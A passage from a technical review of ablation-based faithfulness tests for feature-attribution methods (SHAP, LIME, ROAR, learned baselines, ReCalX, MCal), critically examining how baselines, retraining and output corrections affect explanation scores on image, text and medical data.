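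Some tests hardly check even the summary. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full input and for the baseline. SHAP values do this by construction, so passing the test reveals nothing about the model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the usual tests may also compare methods unfairly when their scores cause different amounts of information to be removed, and it corrects for the expected loss when it tests explanations of language models.

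### How the baseline decides the winner

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied how the fill affects deletion and insertion scores for images. They began with a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and asked which explanation gets the best deletion score. If the test replaces features with zero, switching off feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best explanation ranks features by $w_i x_i$, largest first. Four well-known methods, including RISE and occlusion (which covers one part of the input at a time), produce exactly this order for a linear model.

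The calculation extends to any fixed baseline $r$. Switching off feature $i$ then lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i),$$

which is also the feature's Shapley value under baseline removal with $r$. For a linear model, then, SHAP with the test's own baseline always gets a perfect mark. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the case (2, 5). With a baseline of (0, 0), the two drops are 6 and 5, so $x_1$ should come first. With a baseline of (1.5, 1), they are 1.5 and 4, so $x_2$ should. The model and the case are the same, and each test would mark the other's best explanation as inferior.

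In a second proof, Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency, which ranks features by $w_i$ alone, is the best method for a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. This proof has a sign error. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so removing the features with the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score. The result holds if the test subtracts the noise. Their general conclusion still holds, since the best order depends on $w_i$ in this test and on $w_i x_i$ in the other.

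Real networks showed the same instability. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and computed deletion scores with different baselines. They used up to 11 baselines across their experiments, including black, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequencies. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed a great deal with the baseline, so a researcher could look for a baseline that favoured a particular method.

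Insertion rankings were much more stable for this network, but that may not be a reason to prefer insertion. Picard and colleagues measured how strange each altered picture was to the network by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the most similar training image. On average, strongly out-of-distribution pictures accounted for 80% of the insertion score and 20% of the deletion score. Insertion starts from a picture that contains only the baseline, so a method does well if its first few patches make the picture recognisable again. A stable ranking may therefore reflect how well each method makes strange pictures recognisable to the network, whichever baseline made them strange.

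*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion, because it tests pictures close to the original. The paper adds that sharply focused explanations tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. Its own method did best on deletion, while RISE excelled on insertion. Picard and colleagues found that, for a vision transformer, insertion rankings also varied somewhat with the baseline, and deletion was as unreliable as before. Other researchers had proposed subtracting one score from the other as a remedy, but the problem remained when Picard and colleagues tried this with ten baselines and twelve methods.

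### A baseline made for one model

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information, which they measure by how far the network's raw class scores fall, and to keep the picture in distribution, which they measure by the same distance as before. None of the existing baselines they tested did both. The more information a baseline removed, the further out of distribution the pictures were. For most baselines, the network still confidently predicted some class when the picture contained only the baseline.

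Infilling does not solve this either, because the generator may restore what the test removed. In an example from Picard and colleagues, one explanation selected scattered random pixels and another selected coherent regions. A generator restored much the same picture in both cases, so the two explanations would have received similar deletion scores even though they had almost nothing in common.

They propose a baseline made for the network under test. Its last layer turns a list of internal features into class scores. If $g(x)$ is that list for a picture $x$, they search for a picture that makes every feature zero:

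$$\min_x \lVert g(x) \rVert^2.$$

To keep the result from looking like noise, they treat the picture as a sum of waves, fix each wave's strength at its dataset average, and adjust only the waves' positions. The resulting pictures differ widely between networks, which supports their view that what counts as an "empty" picture depends on the model.

This baseline offered a better trade-off between the two measures than the existing ones, removing information more efficiently while staying closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best picture. The search also makes the complete picture empty to the network, but the test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, where their edges may still affect the network's output. More importantly, both measures describe the altered pictures, so they do not show that the explanations that score best with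 this baseline are right.

### Random search against LIME

If a high ablation score meant a good explanation, anyone could produce good explanations by guessing and keeping whichever guess scored best. Hase and colleagues tried this on text with a random search, which drew random sets of tokens, calculated the sufficiency of each, and returned the best. It used no theory of importance and fitted no surrogate. They compared methods on six datasets, allowing each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. On each dataset, they tested ordinary BERT classifiers and classifiers also trained on reduced texts. Their main results cover both kinds of classifier on five of the datasets, which makes ten comparisons.

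Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest gap was on SNLI with ordinary classifiers, where LIME scored 20.0 points and random search scored −1.5. A negative score means the classifier was more confident with a few of the words than with all of them. Other gaps were tiny, such as −5.90 against −5.97 on MultiRC. LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of the ten. A more systematic search, which starts from ten random sets and keeps any small change that improves the score, had the best sufficiency on all five datasets.

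This comparison is weaker evidence about LIME than it might seem, because random search chooses words by their test score, whereas LIME estimates a score for every word and then submits the highest-scoring ones to the test. Searching would be the right approach if "the explanation" simply meant the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction. Hase and colleagues accept this for classifiers that have learned to handle reduced texts. For other classifiers, the set that the search finds may be a fragment that happens to trigger a confident answer.

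Hase and colleagues' own results give some reason to worry about this. Scores were often better for ordinary classifiers, which had never seen reduced texts and were worse at handling them, than for classifiers trained on such texts. With random search on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for the others. On SNLI, sufficiency was −1.5 for ordinary classifiers and a much worse 15.4 for the others. They explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar. Some of the difference could also arise because classifiers trained on reduced texts may learn to use several clues, so that losing the main ones does less harm.

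### Removing features and retraining

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced, avoids unfamiliar inputs by training new models on the altered data:

1. Use the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
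4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

An explainer scores better the further accuracy falls when the pixels it ranks highest are removed. Hooker and colleagues tested gradient-based methods, not LIME or SHAP, on three image datasets. Without retraining, the three basic methods appeared to work, because removing their top-ranked pixels quickly ruined the original network's accuracy. After retraining, they did no better than a random ranking and often worse. Two methods that combine the explanations of many noisy copies of an image did far better than random.

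Pham and colleagues used ROAR on film reviews. Classifiers trained on the full texts were right 92.6% of the time. When a random 10% of the words were removed, retrained classifiers were right 89.2% of the time. When the removed words were instead the 10% ranked as most important, accuracy fell to 74.6% for explanations made by deleting words and 76.2% for those made by averaging over BERT's substitutes. Both methods had clearly found informative words. When larger shares of the words were removed, the difference between the two methods was no longer statistically significant.

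The main objection to ROAR is that the model it tests is not the one that produced the explanations, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model. In the table with two columns that are always equal, suppose the first column is also the correct answer and the model uses only that column. A correct explanation names the first column, but after that column is removed, a retrained model uses the second and loses no accuracy. ROAR therefore gives the correct explanation the same score as one that names the column the original model ignored.

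Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy after retraining makes it very likely that the removed features informed the original model. That seems fair, since the original had the same design and had learned from the same features. The argument doesn't help when accuracy stays high, although testing several removal levels can show when the last copy of some information disappears. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR judges a large set of explanations at once, so it cannot check the explanation of one person's loan decision.

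Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way to get a good ROAR score. They blurred the explanations before the test, without using the model or the images. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another smoothing method lowered it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the class.

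Their explanation is that ROAR gives better scores to methods that remove pixels in compact blocks. On bird photographs, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels removed were right 71.0% of the time. When the missing half was a single random rectangle, accuracy was 28.2%. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model, so the difference of over 40 points came from shape alone. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so scattered gaps leave most of it in place. This may also partly explain why the two winning methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiment did well, since both tended to remove whole objects.

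The blurring result is less decisive than the rectangle result. Averaging neighbouring scores adds no information, but it can make a noisy explanation more accurate, just as blurring a grainy photograph can make it easier to recognise. Some of the 76 improvements could therefore be real. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each explanation's smoothness alongside its ROAR score, so that readers can see whether smoothness might explain the ranking.

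### From a changed output to a reason

Deleting "overlong" from the imaginary review lowered the model's output from 0.95 to 0.80. This shows that this model's output differs by 0.15 between the two texts, however strange the shorter one is, which is enough for someone who wants to know what the model does with that text. The claim that the model relied on "overlong" is stronger and needs support on several points.

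The change in prediction must come from losing the feature, not from whatever replaced it. One can partly check this by applying the same replacement to random components of the same number, size and shape. Jain and colleagues included a random ranking in their top-k test on ResNet-50, and so found that blackening almost any squares changed the prediction. Another check is to repeat the test with a second removal rule, preferably one the explainer did not use. If an explanation beats its rivals under deletion, substitution and an attention mask, it is unlikely to have succeeded just because it shares a removal rule with the test.

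To show that an explanation is right, a test result must also be about what the model did with the complete input. A sufficiency test measures the model's response to a few words on their own, which can be the opposite of its response to them in context, as with "good" in "not good".

An unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one. Deleting "dull" from the imaginary review has no effect, but only because "lifeless" remains. Deleting both lowers the output by 0.3. To conclude that a model ignored a feature, a tester would have to remove it together with any others that could stand in for it, and confirm that whatever was put in its place did not restore it.

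Finally, someone has to decide what "relied on" means in each case. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposal to choose these reasons by their average baseline Shapley values. They found that the purpose and form of the notice justify some of the choices in this procedure but leave others open. If a notice gives "too much debt" as a reason, a successful ablation would show that replacing the applicant's debt figure with a different one changed the predicted risk, but the applicant would still need to know which replacement figure the bank had used.

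## Whether models can be made fit for missing features

A bank can disclose the figure it substituted for an applicant's debt, but its model may never have learned to handle the altered application. Researchers have tried to fix this by training models on inputs with features removed, searching for baseline values that a model treats as missing, and correcting a model's outputs afterwards. Some of these fixes also change the model that the user wanted to understand.

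### The right answer with less evidence

Judging a repair requires knowing what a model should output when part of its input is missing. For a classifier, a sensible standard is the probability of each class given the remaining features, $p(y \mid x_S)$. For a blank scan, as for the MASK token in the sentiment dictionary, this is the overall share of each class.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) proves that training a model with random masks moves it towards this standard. Suppose a training set contains "a dull film" three times, labelled "negative", and "a fine film" once, labelled "positive". Masking the adjective turns all four texts into "a film", but their labels stay the same. The model's average error is lowest if it gives "a film" a 0.25 probability of being positive. Training on the original labels therefore doesn't teach a model to act as if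 it still had the missing word.

A developer can also leave the original model unchanged and train a stand-in to reproduce its outputs from a subset of the features. The best possible stand-in returns the original's expected output given the remaining features, which Covert and colleagues point out is conditional removal. *FastSHAP* (2021) uses such a stand-in by default, partly because the resulting explanations reflect the information in each feature rather than how the original model computes its output. That is a drawback for an auditor who wants to know which features the original uses.

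Stand-ins also need a way to detect missing features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the network the mask as an extra input, so it can learn to distinguish a real zero from a switched-off column. This would help with wafer maps, where zero already means "no wafer here".

### Training on reduced inputs

Hase and colleagues call their method counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They choose these tokens at random, because running an explainer on every training text would take far too long.

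They tested the method with BERT on SNLI, using ten random seeds. When they removed random tokens from the test texts, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with ordinary training. After this training, the choice of removal rule also made almost no difference, although with 80% of the tokens removed, accuracy was still 2.23 points higher with the attention mask than with the zero vector. Across six datasets, the training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points.

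Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train models on a wider range of missing input. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch complete and masks a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. They trained two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic reasoning tasks, the larger model failed to learn in up to three of five runs.

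One check tests how a model responds to lost evidence by masking every token, which leaves only the length of the text as input. The model should still do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning reached this level, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

Nobody knows how accurate an ideal model would be on partly masked texts, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF. It records how a network's internal values are distributed on randomly masked texts, then calculates how unusual the values for a new text are. They applied it to texts with the highest-ranked tokens masked, because these may still be unusual for a model that can handle random gaps. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. The test can detect a difference but can't prove that a text is in distribution, and it doesn't measure whether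 the model's answer is any good, so the accuracy checks are still necessary.

Masked fine-tuning makes reduced texts familiar to the model, but the evidence that it makes explanations more faithful is weaker. On film reviews, Madsen and colleagues compared masking the tokens an explanation ranked highest with masking random ones. The average difference in accuracy was 51.6 points for explanations made by masking one token at a time and 31.8 points for integrated gradients, a method based on the model's gradients. However, the one-token method removes tokens the same way the test does. Madsen and colleagues did not run the test on models with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider it invalid there, so they could not measure how much the training improved the explanations.

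Training on reduced inputs also changes what the model can do. In the table with two columns that are always equal, suppose the correct answer is the value of the first column. An ordinary model may use only $x_1$, and marginal removal then gives attributions of (0.5, 0) for the case (1, 1). A model trained with masks learns to predict the answer from $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is off. Its attributions are (0.25, 0.25), even if it uses only $x_1$ when both columns are present, because the score for $x_2$ comes from its predictions with $x_1$ off.

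If the bank also uses the retrained model for its decisions, that backup is at least a real property of the model in use. Madsen and colleagues insist on this condition because people would otherwise analyse a different model from the one they deploy. A bank that retrained a copy only for explanations could tell an auditor that $x_2$ matters when the model making the decisions ignores it.

### Learning a value that means "absent"

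Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, leave the model unchanged and look for better baseline values. They treat a network's output as a sum of effects, each of which occurs only when a particular set of features is present. For example, a network might recognise a bird's head only when the forehead, eyes and beak appear together. If the explainer blurs the forehead instead of fully removing it, part of this joint effect may remain, and the calculation wrongly attributes it to the eyes and beak.

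With $v(T)$ for the output when only the features in $T$ are on, the effect that belongs to the whole set $S$ and to none of its smaller subsets is

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The joint effect of two features is the output with both on, minus the two outputs with only one on, plus the output with both off. Ren and colleagues define the true absent state as the baseline that leaves the fewest sizeable effects, because a wrong baseline splits one joint effect into many smaller ones.

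They illustrate this with a function like $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$ and the case (3, 4):

| Baseline | Both off | Only $x_1$ on | Only $x_2$ on | Both on | Effects of $x_1$, $x_2$ and the pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −4, −3, 6 | (−1, 0) |

With the baseline (2, 3), switching off either feature makes the product zero, so a single joint effect accounts for the whole output. Ren and colleagues call the other baseline, (1, 1), incorrect and its Shapley values wrong. But those values correctly explain why the output is 1 for this case and 2 for (1, 1). They are wrong only if the user wanted to compare this case with one where the features are absent, and if the baseline that gives the simplest explanation is the right definition of absence.

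For a single case, the baseline that gives the simplest explanation is the case itself, because switching features off then changes nothing and every effect is zero. Defining absence by simplicity therefore requires a baseline shared by many cases, and even that baseline may be quite ordinary. In a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, the effect of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $b_i$ is its baseline value. The total size of these effects across cases is smallest when $b_i$ is the feature's median, so switching off age would mean replacing it with a middle-aged person's age.

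Counting every effect takes too long, so Ren and colleagues have the computer adjust the baseline until features have little effect when few others are on. They tested the learned baselines on 20 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, masking random squares and measuring how much of the original effects remained or reappeared in new forms. After they subtracted the amount found in pure noise, the remaining effects were 12% of the original total with learned baselines, 40% with conditional removal and between 66% and 80% with zero, average or blurred values. The method was designed to reduce these effects, so the result shows that the search works but not that its definition of absence is correct.

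On a set of artificial functions, 100% of the Shapley values computed with learned baselines were correct, compared with 34% for KernelSHAP. This result also calls for caution, because Ren and colleagues derived the correct values from the simplest account of each function, which favours their method. Learned baselines are a promising way to achieve neutrality for models that detect combinations of features, and they explain the model actually in use. But they don't guarantee familiarity, and they may not provide the comparison a user wants.

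### Correcting a model's confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) studied what happens to calibration when an explainer removes features.

They begin with the value of a set of features $S$ for the model's overall performance, measured as the average error with everything off minus the average error with only $S$ on. They prove that

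$$V(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term is the distance between the true class frequencies, $P_Y$, and the model's output for the empty input, $f_\varnothing$. The middle term is the information about the correct answer $Y$ in the model's output when the features in $S$ are on. The last term is the calibration error of that output. If the model is perfectly calibrated, only the middle term remains.

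The formula shows how an empty input can distort importance scores. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour, but the model gives a blank scan a tumour probability of only 0.1. The first term is then $0.6\ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.9)$, or about 0.75. If showing the model a patch of plain background raises that probability to 0.6, the patch gets a score of about 0.75 even though it contains no information about tumours.

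Decker and colleagues propose a correction called ReCalX, which divides the model's raw class scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above one makes the model less confident. ReCalX uses labeled examples to fit a separate temperature for each of ten levels of feature removal.

On ImageNet, with removed areas set to zero, ReCalX cut the largest calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 0.418 to 0.013. For a vision transformer, it cut the error from 0.262 to 0.008, while a single temperature fitted to complete images increased it to 0.306. Good calibration on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't carry over to inputs with features removed. In some other tests the error fell much less, for example from 0.083 to 0.077 for one network on credit data.

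Decker and colleagues also removed the three columns of an electricity dataset that SHAP ranked highest and retrained the model. Its error rose by 33% when the ranking was based on corrected outputs and by 24% when it was based on the original ones. Like ROAR, this test measures information in the data, not what the original model relied on. It is reasonable evidence for a correction meant to measure information, but an auditor who needs to know what the original model relied on would need other evidence.

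Their guarantee for individual explanations is less useful. It limits the average squared error in the attributions, but at 95% confidence the limit is at least 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their average squared error cannot exceed 4 even without the guarantee.

Temperature scaling also can't change which class has the highest score. ReCalX therefore preserves the model's original predictions, but it can't correct the "healthy" label that a network gave the brain scan once irrelevant patches were removed. If the network gives "healthy" a probability of 90%, a higher temperature can lower this towards 50% but never below it.

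### How MCal works

Sridhar and colleagues proposed MCal in March 2026 for this kind of error. The network in their brain-scan example, a vision transformer, still predicted "tumour" when given only some of the relevant features. Across many scans, blacking out patches shifted its predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, so lost evidence alone cannot easily explain the shift.

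MCal leaves the network itself frozen and adds a small correction to its output:

1. Take a collection of inputs and record the class that the model predicts for each complete one.
2. Remove a fixed share of the components at random and record the model's raw class scores, $z$, for each reduced copy.
3. Find a matrix $W$ and a list of constants $b$ that turn these scores into corrected ones, $Wz + b$, which best predict the recorded classes.
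4. Repeat this for other shares, such as 10%, 20% and 30%.
5. When LIME or SHAP queries the model, apply the correction fitted for the nearest share.

For a model with $m$ classes, each correction contains only $m^2 + m$ numbers, or 20 for a model that sorts brain scans into four types. Fitting a correction cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and 5,000 steps took at most five seconds.

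In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, the model gives a reduced scan a 30% probability of "tumour", and MCal raises this to 60%. With two classes, adding about 1.25 to the log odds of "tumour" produces this change. MCal would add the same amount for every scan with that share of patches missing, and so remove a general drift towards "healthy".

They tested it on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions and XGBoost, a collection of decision trees, for tabular data. The table shows their measure of missingness bias, the divergence between class frequencies on complete and reduced inputs, averaged over removal rates. Lower values mean less bias.

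| Dataset | Unmodified model | Retrained on reduced inputs | Built-in support for gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | **0.0007** | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | **0.0088** |
| BreakHis (breast tissue images) | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | **0.0043** |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | **0.0009** |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | **0.0090** |
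| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | **0.0050** |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | **0.00002** |
| CTG (table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | **0.0034** |

MCal had the best (lowest) score on seven datasets, and retraining did best on brain scans. But the comparison put retraining at a disadvantage. Sridhar and colleagues retrained each model once, with each component removed half the time, and then tested it at all removal rates, while MCal had a separate correction for each rate. A single MCal correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

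Using a model's built-in support for missing features made the bias worse on three datasets. XGBoost accepts blank cells, but leaving cells blank doubled its bias on Breast Cancer and almost tripled it on CTG compared with filling in column averages, probably because decision trees can learn how to handle blanks only if their training data contain them. On brain scans, hiding the removed patches with an attention mask also did slightly worse than painting them black, although Jain and colleagues had found that leaving patches out helped on everyday photographs.

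Sridhar and colleagues also tried ordinary temperature scaling, which should leave this measure unchanged because it never changes the predicted class. On the three tables, the scores were identical to those of the unmodified models, but on MedMCQA the reported bias rose from 0.189 to 0.781. Temperature scaling cannot cause that increase, so the MedMCQA entry may contain an error.

### When the answer ought to change

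MCal learns to predict the model's original output from an input with some features removed. This looks like a mistake, because removing a tumour from the input should sometimes change the output from "tumour" to something else. If the correction simply restored the original output, removing a feature would have no effect, and the explanation would assign that feature no importance.

MCal's fitting procedure mostly avoids this problem. The constants in $b$ ensure that, over all the reduced copies used for fitting, the average corrected probability of each class equals the share of complete inputs that the model assigned to that class. Suppose the model classified 60% of the complete scans as "tumour", and the reduced copies are entirely black. All the copies produce the same raw scores, so the best correction returns 0.6 for every one, which is the right answer when the scans contain no evidence.

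The objection applies more strongly to the measure of bias. This measure counts only the most probable class, so even this sensible model scores 0.51, as in the earlier tumour example. A model that labelled a random 60% of blank scans "tumour" would get a perfect score of zero, though its answers would be worthless. The very low scores in the table therefore show that MCal restores the balance between classes, but not that it gives the right answer for each input. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the measure differs from what MCal optimises.

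Sridhar and colleagues also report two scores for explanations of brain scans, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which they call sensitivity. Both scores fell after the correction, for LIME and for SHAP. The researchers take the lower sufficiency as a sign of better explanations and the lower comprehensiveness as a sign of a more robust model.

But a correction can lower both scores without improving the explanation at all. Suppose the model gives a complete scan a 0.95 probability of "tumour", and a correction adds 0.2 to its output for every reduced copy:

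| Input | Original output | Drop | Corrected output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top-ranked patches | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Everything except those patches | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The patch ranking is the same before and after, and a random ranking would have benefited just as much. DeYoung and colleagues treat high comprehensiveness as good, so by their standard the explanations got worse. These results therefore do little to answer the objection. They also come from one dataset and a single correction for all removal rates.

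Accuracy is more relevant, because it depends on the correct labels. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improved accuracy on reduced inputs at every removal rate, but they also describe the corrected and uncorrected accuracies as comparable, so some gains were probably small. In a synthetic example with three classes, accuracy rose from 59% to 93%. MCal uses only the model's output, so a gain like this means that the output already contained evidence for the correct class, even where the model predicted the wrong one. This supports their view that the bias can be superficial.

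A more convincing test would use scans on which a radiologist had outlined the tumour. Blacking out the tumour should lower the corrected probability of "tumour" towards the overall frequency of tumours, while blacking out an equal area elsewhere should leave it high. A correction that kept the probability high in both cases would be wrong, because blacking out the tumour removes real evidence.

### The corrected model and the one in use

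MCal changes the explained model less than retraining does. In the table with two equal columns, suppose a model returns $x_1$ as a probability and switched-off columns are replaced with their average, 0.5. When $x_1$ is off, the output is 0.5 whatever $x_2$ is, so MCal cannot learn anything from $x_2$. The attributions for the case (1, 1) remain (0.5, 0), and an auditor would correctly conclude that the model ignores the second column.

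This restriction also limits what MCal can repair. If blacking out patches gives a scan with a tumour exactly the same scores as a healthy one, no correction of the scores can separate them. KernelSHAP adds another problem because it must match the output for the empty input exactly. Sridhar and colleagues fitted corrections for inputs missing up to 15 of 16 image patches, or up to nine tenths of the words or columns, so the empty input would get a correction meant for inputs with something left.

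Sridhar and colleagues intend the corrected model to replace the original in use. A hospital that did this would be explaining the model that made its diagnoses. If it applied MCal only inside the explainer, the explanation would describe the original network plus a correction that wasn't used in the diagnosis. That may be acceptable when the correction barely changes the output for complete scans and the doctor wants to know which areas contain the evidence. But an engineer who wants to know how a damaged scan affects the network needs the original outputs, including the misdiagnosis that MCal would remove.

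People who use a model over the internet can't retrain it, but they may be able to correct its outputs. Sridhar and colleagues tried MCal on selected MedQA questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In one example about drug side effects, the correction raised LIME's score for "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs. It also made "suprapubic", which only describes where the patient felt pain, less dominant. Sridhar and colleagues caution that experts still need to check such results, and a medically sensible score doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini relied on the word. MCal also needs the model's scores for each possible answer, which some providers don't return.
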